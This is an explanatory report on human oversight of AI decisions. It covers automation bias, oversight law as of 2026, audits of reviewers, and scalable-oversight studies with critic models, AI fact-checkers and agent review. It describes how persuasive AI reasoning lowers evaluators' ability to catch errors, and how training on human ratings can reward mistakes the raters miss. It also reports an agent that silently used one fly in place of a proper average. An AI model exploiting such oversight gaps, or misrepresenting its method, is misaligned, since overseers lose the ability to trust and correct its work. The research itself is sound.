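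Reviewers may also check an AI less strictly than they would check a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI, and asked what mark the exercise deserved.

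The table shows the average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. The last column adjusts for differences between the groups, such as subject, county and teaching experience.

| Given mark | From a colleague | From an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to +0.41) |

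Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. Goulas et al. describe the remaining error as 22% larger with the AI label, which is the adjusted difference divided by the error with the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect in either direction.

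Whether the given mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague mattered less than the mark itself. It was three points off, and although the teachers had the information to correct it, their own marks were still about a point and a half from the fair mark on average, even when the given mark was attributed to a colleague. Persuading reviewers to treat an AI exactly like a colleague would remove only a small part of this error.

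It's less clear why the label had an effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague under both kinds of mark, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given. The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

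The experiment used one invented exercise per teacher, and no student's grade depended on the answer. Real marking is harder because nobody supplies a list of correct answers. Still, the result is worrying for accountability because teachers corrected errors less often when those errors hurt the student.

### When oversight protects the system

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe.

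Green's best example is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court worried that a risk score called COMPAS was inaccurate and biased, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases all the court's worries still apply. If the court didn't trust the score, it should have kept judges from using it until someone improved it.

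Human oversight also lets an organisation take credit for a technology and blame its staff for the errors. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Green reports that the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives this tool.

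Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm for an important decision, it would have to publish a report that justified both the algorithm and the plan for overseeing it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits. For the rest, the agency would consider how far it could trust the algorithm and how much the decision depended on individual circumstances:

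| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly automate | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would first test the combination with members of the public, then with the staff who would use it, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed it in public and approved it.

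This proposal addresses the main weakness of most oversight rules, which is that nobody has to show that the oversight works. The evidence on overrides and automation bias mostly supports Green's doubts about reviewers, although some do improve on the algorithm, like the 10% of bail judges who beat it when they overrode its recommendations. His other claim, that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems, is plausible but rests on a few cases. Woods's complaint about bias against machines also applies here. Green makes people the default and requires proof that the algorithm works, but an agency's existing staff may never have passed such a test. If they judge worse than a simple formula would, a long approval process also harms people.

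### Why people may want a human anyway

People who receive a decision may care about more than its accuracy. In comments at the end of the grading experiment, teachers asked whether an AI would know that a student had been ill or that a class had missed lessons because its teacher was away. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year, a question that more accurate marking would not settle. About three-quarters of the critical comments raised moral concerns of this kind, and the rest were about technical limits.

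A person can hear about such circumstances, decide they justify an exception, and take responsibility for it. That gives someone a reason to want a human decision, or at least a right of appeal to a human, even if the AI makes fewer errors. Green accepts part of this argument, since he wants people to keep control of decisions that need discretion, but he objects to treating their presence as protection against a bad algorithm.

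However, people seem to be satisfied with very little human involvement. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

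Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which an organisation can make a flawed process look fair by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing. The experiments show that people value a human decision, but their approval of a process is not evidence that a human really made the decision.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the relevant laws are now written to exclude reviewers who only approve what the machine proposes. Many of them are modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human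 intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Official European guidance, which Green quotes, addresses this by requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test therefore depends on how much the score determines the outcome, even if a person formally makes the final decision. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", so an organisation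 whose staff almost always follow a score can't be sure that their approval makes any legal difference.

In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. A reviewer who doesn't know what affected the score can't give that explanation.

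Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may achieve little, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when the advice they received contained errors. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

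The EU postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, student assessment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police. A second reviewer might have helped in Detroit, but two people looking at the same misleading match can easily make the same mistake.

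Britain loosened its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". It doesn't fully define that phrase, but it makes the extent of profiling relevant and lets ministers add detail.

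California's more specific privacy rules cover businesses that use technology to replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already doing so must comply by January 2027. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must notify people and usually either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a qualified human. California's separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only help a person decide, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a system from them.

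| Law | What the reviewer needs | If there is no such reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to official guidance | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support and a system designed for oversight | The organisation breaks the law once the duties apply |
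| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, only partly defined | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards |
| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other information, authority to change the decision | The business owes notice and usually an opt-out or a human appeal |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time per case or requires organisations to measure how many of the AI's errors their reviewers catch. A company could therefore appoint a trained reviewer with full authority, assign that person 170 cases an hour, and still show a regulator respectable documentation.

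### Requirements that someone can check

An organisation should first decide what the reviewer is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) recommends clarifying the human's role and regulating the person and the machine as one system, and draws lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A reviewer who looks for errors needs time and evidence, while one who hears appeals also needs to meet the applicant and be free to make exceptions. The table restates the legal idea of meaningful human involvement as questions an auditor could answer.

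| Requirement | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Authority | Can reviewers reverse a decision without a manager's permission, and what happened to those who did? |
| Competence | How accurately do they judge old cases without the AI? |
| Time per case | How long do they spend, compared with a careful review without the AI? |
| Independent information | Can they see the original file, and did they open it? |
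| Logged reasons | Do they give reasons from the file when they accept the AI's answer as well as when they override it? |
| Audits of overrides | Does a second evaluator, who doesn't know the AI's answer, judge a random sample of cases again? |
| Route of appeal | How many people appeal, how long do they wait, and how often do they win? |

This list isn't complete. Mahlow (2026), in *Factors That Matter*, identifies 14 factors that influence meaningful human involvement in just one field, online content moderation, and some of them may be hard to see in any individual reviewer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, and that a confident-looking score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion.

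Time is the easiest requirement to check. A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If a careful review takes ten minutes, the reviewer can do only 48 properly. Unless the organisation hires more reviewers, it would be more honest to choose 48 cases for a proper review and treat the other 192 as automated, with any notice and rights of appeal the law requires for automated decisions.

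Logged reasons need more care. Some organisations make staff write a justification and get a supervisor's approval only when they override the algorithm, which makes accepting a bad recommendation much easier than rejecting it. Reviewers should also have to justify a random sample of acceptances, without knowing in advance which ones. Even then, the log may be misleading. Screeners at MIT Solve adopted the AI's reasons, and most analysts in the coin-flip trial never mentioned the agent that had influenced them. Recording the reviewer's own view before showing them the AI's would help.

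The rate at which reviewers override the AI is a poor measure of the quality of their review. Organisations often report this rate because it is easy to collect, and Green notes that some regulators also treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Suppose four reviewers each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong in 100 of them.

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final errors |
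|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 300 | 90 | 210 | 220 |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A removes most of the AI's errors while B nearly doubles them. C looks like a rubber stamp but does better than B. D appears the most independent and catches the most errors, but also introduces the most new ones. If the AI were wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override it 1% of the time. A higher target for overrides would encourage that reviewer to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

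An audit therefore has to judge whether the overrides were right and sample the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, since those include the errors the reviewer missed. It should also compare how reviewers treat different groups. Green cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so overrides can add a bias that the algorithm didn't have.

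An appeals process gives people a hearing and directs reviewers' time to disputed cases, but it misses many errors. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and that 20 of the wrongly refused and 90 of the others appeal. With 55 hours available, reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each of the 110 appeals, compared with just over three minutes per case if they reviewed every refusal. But even if they decide every appeal correctly, the 80 wrongly refused people who didn't appeal remain refused. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal.

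Appeals are most useful for correcting grades that are too low, since a student who deserved 8 and got 5 has a reason to complain. The Greek teachers corrected this kind of error less often when they blamed an AI. Only a random audit is likely to find grades that are too high, such as a 5 for a student who deserved 2.

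## Does human review still help when the work being judged comes from an AI?

AI developers also need human evaluators to help train models and check how the models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. If raters keep missing a certain kind of mistake, training can reward the model for making it.

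Human review works best when judging an answer is easier than producing one. That is true of a short joke, but a rater may need hours to find the flaw in a long program, and AI output keeps getting longer and more complex. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term "amplified oversight" for having AI help people judge AI, even at tasks the AI does better than they do. An older name is "scalable oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

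### Critic models

In an early test of the idea, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code and describe each one, so they knew what a good critique should find. The critic caught many more of these bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each review.

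Contractors who started from the critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but not more thorough than the critic alone. They helped mainly by removing false alarms, since the critic often reported bugs that didn't exist. The code samples were short, so the test provides little evidence about software spread over many files.

Researchers have since tried several other ways to help a person judge a stronger system. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Process reward models score each step of an AI's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank such methods for AI agents in real use, partly because the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step is often clearly right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison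 of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four worked less often as the system under review grew stronger.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Fact-checking is simpler than code review, and it has produced the clearest case of complementarity in judging AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

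The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI scored 60.5% and the workers 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the workers and automating the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

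They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the doubtful sentences. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Only showing the search results and quoted evidence, without the reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual workers. Workers given this help improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no worse where it was wrong.

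When a larger group of workers judged the doubtful sentences with this evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the extra two points may come from practice, since workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided workers improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences between the AI and unaided workers still helped, and this combined system scored 90.3%, higher than the AI alone.

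Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to repeat this success on nine sets of questions, including science, long documents and spotting deceptive behaviour. The AI, GPT-5-mini, scored 68.9% on the test questions, while the majority vote of online workers scored 49.9%. Using confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the workers' answer gave 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone, which could easily be chance.

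Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised the workers' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17 points on questions the AI got right and 5 points on those it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance. In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This helped on some factual questions but not on deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

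### The October 2026 study

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test so far, on tasks closer to real safety work. Evaluators decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The test used 3,957 items from eight data sets. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another, which gave 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that committee's answer.

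Without help, the committees scored 62.5% and the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 65.3%. Someone who always chose correctly between their answers would have scored 78.0%, the ceiling from the four-outcome table. The committees could therefore have corrected more than a third of the AI's errors if someone had known when to trust them over the AI.

The first kind of assistance showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without the AI's confidence. The second kind used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to split the question into parts. Gemini filled in the parts it was confident about, and people could edit those answers and complete the rest. Gemini then combined the parts into a final answer for people to review. The table compares committees with and without each kind of help. The last row follows from the other figures.

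| | Possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change where the AI alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Committee accuracy where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Perfect chooser between committee and AI | 78.0% → about 72% | 76.6% → about 71% |

People who received Gemini's help were two points more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. As a result, the best possible combination of their answers and Gemini's became about five points worse. A developer who measured only people's accuracy would miss this decline and think the assistance had worked.

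The loss matters more when some errors are worse than others. With help, people became better at approving safe plans but worse at stopping unsafe ones. On detailed plans that the household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the possible answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

People rarely corrected Sonnet's mistakes, even when they chose from a list of alternative answers. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, they chose the right one 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the task about users' preferences. The list hid Sonnet's ranking, but the reasons given for its top-ranked answer may still have been more persuasive.

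The smaller questions often left people little to work out for themselves. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions. In one of the preference items, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. All three unaided evaluators picked the reply the user had preferred. The three evaluators with help saw smaller questions whose suggested answers mostly favoured the other reply, and all three picked that one. They took one to six minutes, compared with less than a minute and a half for the unaided evaluators. They may have felt they were reasoning step by step, but the steps mostly repeated the AI's preference.

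Help from a single AI can also make reviewers' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper can't show which scores were better, but an editor who saw only the AI-assisted scores would have missed how much the original reviewers disagreed.

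### Why choosing between them gained so little

Shi and colleagues also tried combining the answers after people and the AI had judged separately. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several rules for choosing whose answer to use. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

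Sonnet's stated confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the human committee got right, so a rule that sent only inconsistent answers to a person would have missed those cases.

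Jain and colleagues had an easier problem because they had one kind of task, a fact-checker built for it and a confidence score that tracked accuracy fairly well. An organisation that reviews one narrow kind of AI output may get the same gain, but the other two studies suggest it can't expect this from a general-purpose model on varied tasks. Jain led or co-led all three studies, so they share methods, and independent teams should repeat them.

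People complemented each AI model better than the other model did. Always choosing the correct answer when either Sonnet or Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when pairing either model with unaided people. The two models tended to fail on the same items. Human committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets, although the committees were slightly less accurate overall. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore consider which errors it corrects as well as its accuracy.

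Several features of the study limit these conclusions:

- The evaluators were online workers, and experts might correct more errors or resist bad advice better.
- The tasks were ones on which AI was known to struggle.
- Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the three conditions. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements about the robot, so some of the fall in accuracy there may reflect who they were.
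- The assistants couldn't search the web, while the AI working alone could do so on the two sets of factual questions. This may explain why accuracy on one of them fell by 26 points when people saw the possible answers.

Some of the AI's apparent errors were errors in the answer key. In one case, the AI called an agent's behaviour suspicious and the record showed it was right, but because the answer key was wrong, people who agreed with the AI appeared to have trusted it too much. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, the most the researchers allowed for, and Sonnet was right on all of those items, they would make up 29% of its apparent errors. That could explain part of the fall in corrections. But the fall was large with both kinds of assistance, and both Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that people's accuracy improved little or fell when the AI they saw was wrong.

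Jain and colleagues give reasons to involve people even if AI becomes the more accurate judge. Developers may not be able to trust an AI to evaluate other AIs honestly, and only people can say what people want. The second reason applies to the people whose wishes are at stake, but not necessarily to paid raters. In Shi and colleagues' preference task, Sonnet matched the original user's choice on 53% of the test items, while committees of strangers matched it on 46%. Neither saw the whole conversation. Developers may therefore learn more about what users value by asking the users themselves.

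### Reviewing an agent's work

AI agents make review harder because the final answer is only a small part of what they produce. An agent may write files, run programs and use websites for hours before it reports back. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A user could check the two city names in a few minutes, but reading the messages would take about half an hour.

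A correct answer doesn't show that an AI agent did the work properly. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked the method. If three flies move at 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second, using the middle fly gives the correct average of 5. If the fastest moves at 14 instead, the average is 7, but the agent would still report 5.

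Passi and Singh argue that a person can step in usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button or a request for approval, because these are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. Showing the full log doesn't solve the problem. One biologist preferred a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in alternation when it walks. If the graph doesn't show this, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and a person who knows flies can spot the error in seconds.

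The report therefore recommends that companies that build agents let users trace a result back to the work behind it, set limits before the agent starts and see the few signs that matter for their task. It recommends that organisations that use agents give reviewers time, training and authority, secure access to records after a failure, and review work at more than one level. Its evidence comes largely from one laboratory, but the fly example is enough to show that checking the output can miss a serious error.

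Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's users have to pursue their own goals while approving a stream of requests, and after enough requests they stop reading carefully. They also lose skills they no longer practise, which Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators. If the developer then treats their approvals as signs of good work, training can favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right.

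Mitchell and colleagues want developers to ask users for their own view before showing the agent's, to group related actions for review, and to require a proper check before consequential steps. They say employers should provide breaks, rotate reviewers, have them practise without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They also say the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approving the work. They admit that tracking reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance.

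Grouping requests could help a lot. A user who gives 30 seconds to each of 200 requests a day spends 100 minutes on approvals. In the same time, they could spend ten minutes on each of the ten actions hardest to undo.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while more are on the way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that reviewers will get worse over time. The paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence that experienced people lose skills is still weak, as the colonoscopy study showed. Some of the proposals have also had mixed results elsewhere. For example, making people commit to an answer first did not improve their overall accuracy in earlier experiments. Breaks, separate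 reviewers and planted errors look more promising because they don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired.

A single approval, whether at the start or the end, can miss mistakes even if reviewers' skills haven't declined. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. A reviewer who sees only the final report may miss choices made much earlier, like those the agent influenced in the coin-flip trial. Approving every step isn't practical either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable.

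An agent can look reliable because its reviewers miss its errors. Suppose it makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 actions and reviewers find 5. Its recorded error rate would be 0.5% when the true rate is 2%, and the organisation might relax its checks when it should improve them. Planting known errors among the actions would help the organisation estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers caught 10 of 40 planted errors, and these were about as hard to spot as the real ones, the organisation could estimate that reviewers find about a quarter of real errors, so the 5 they found imply about 20 in total.
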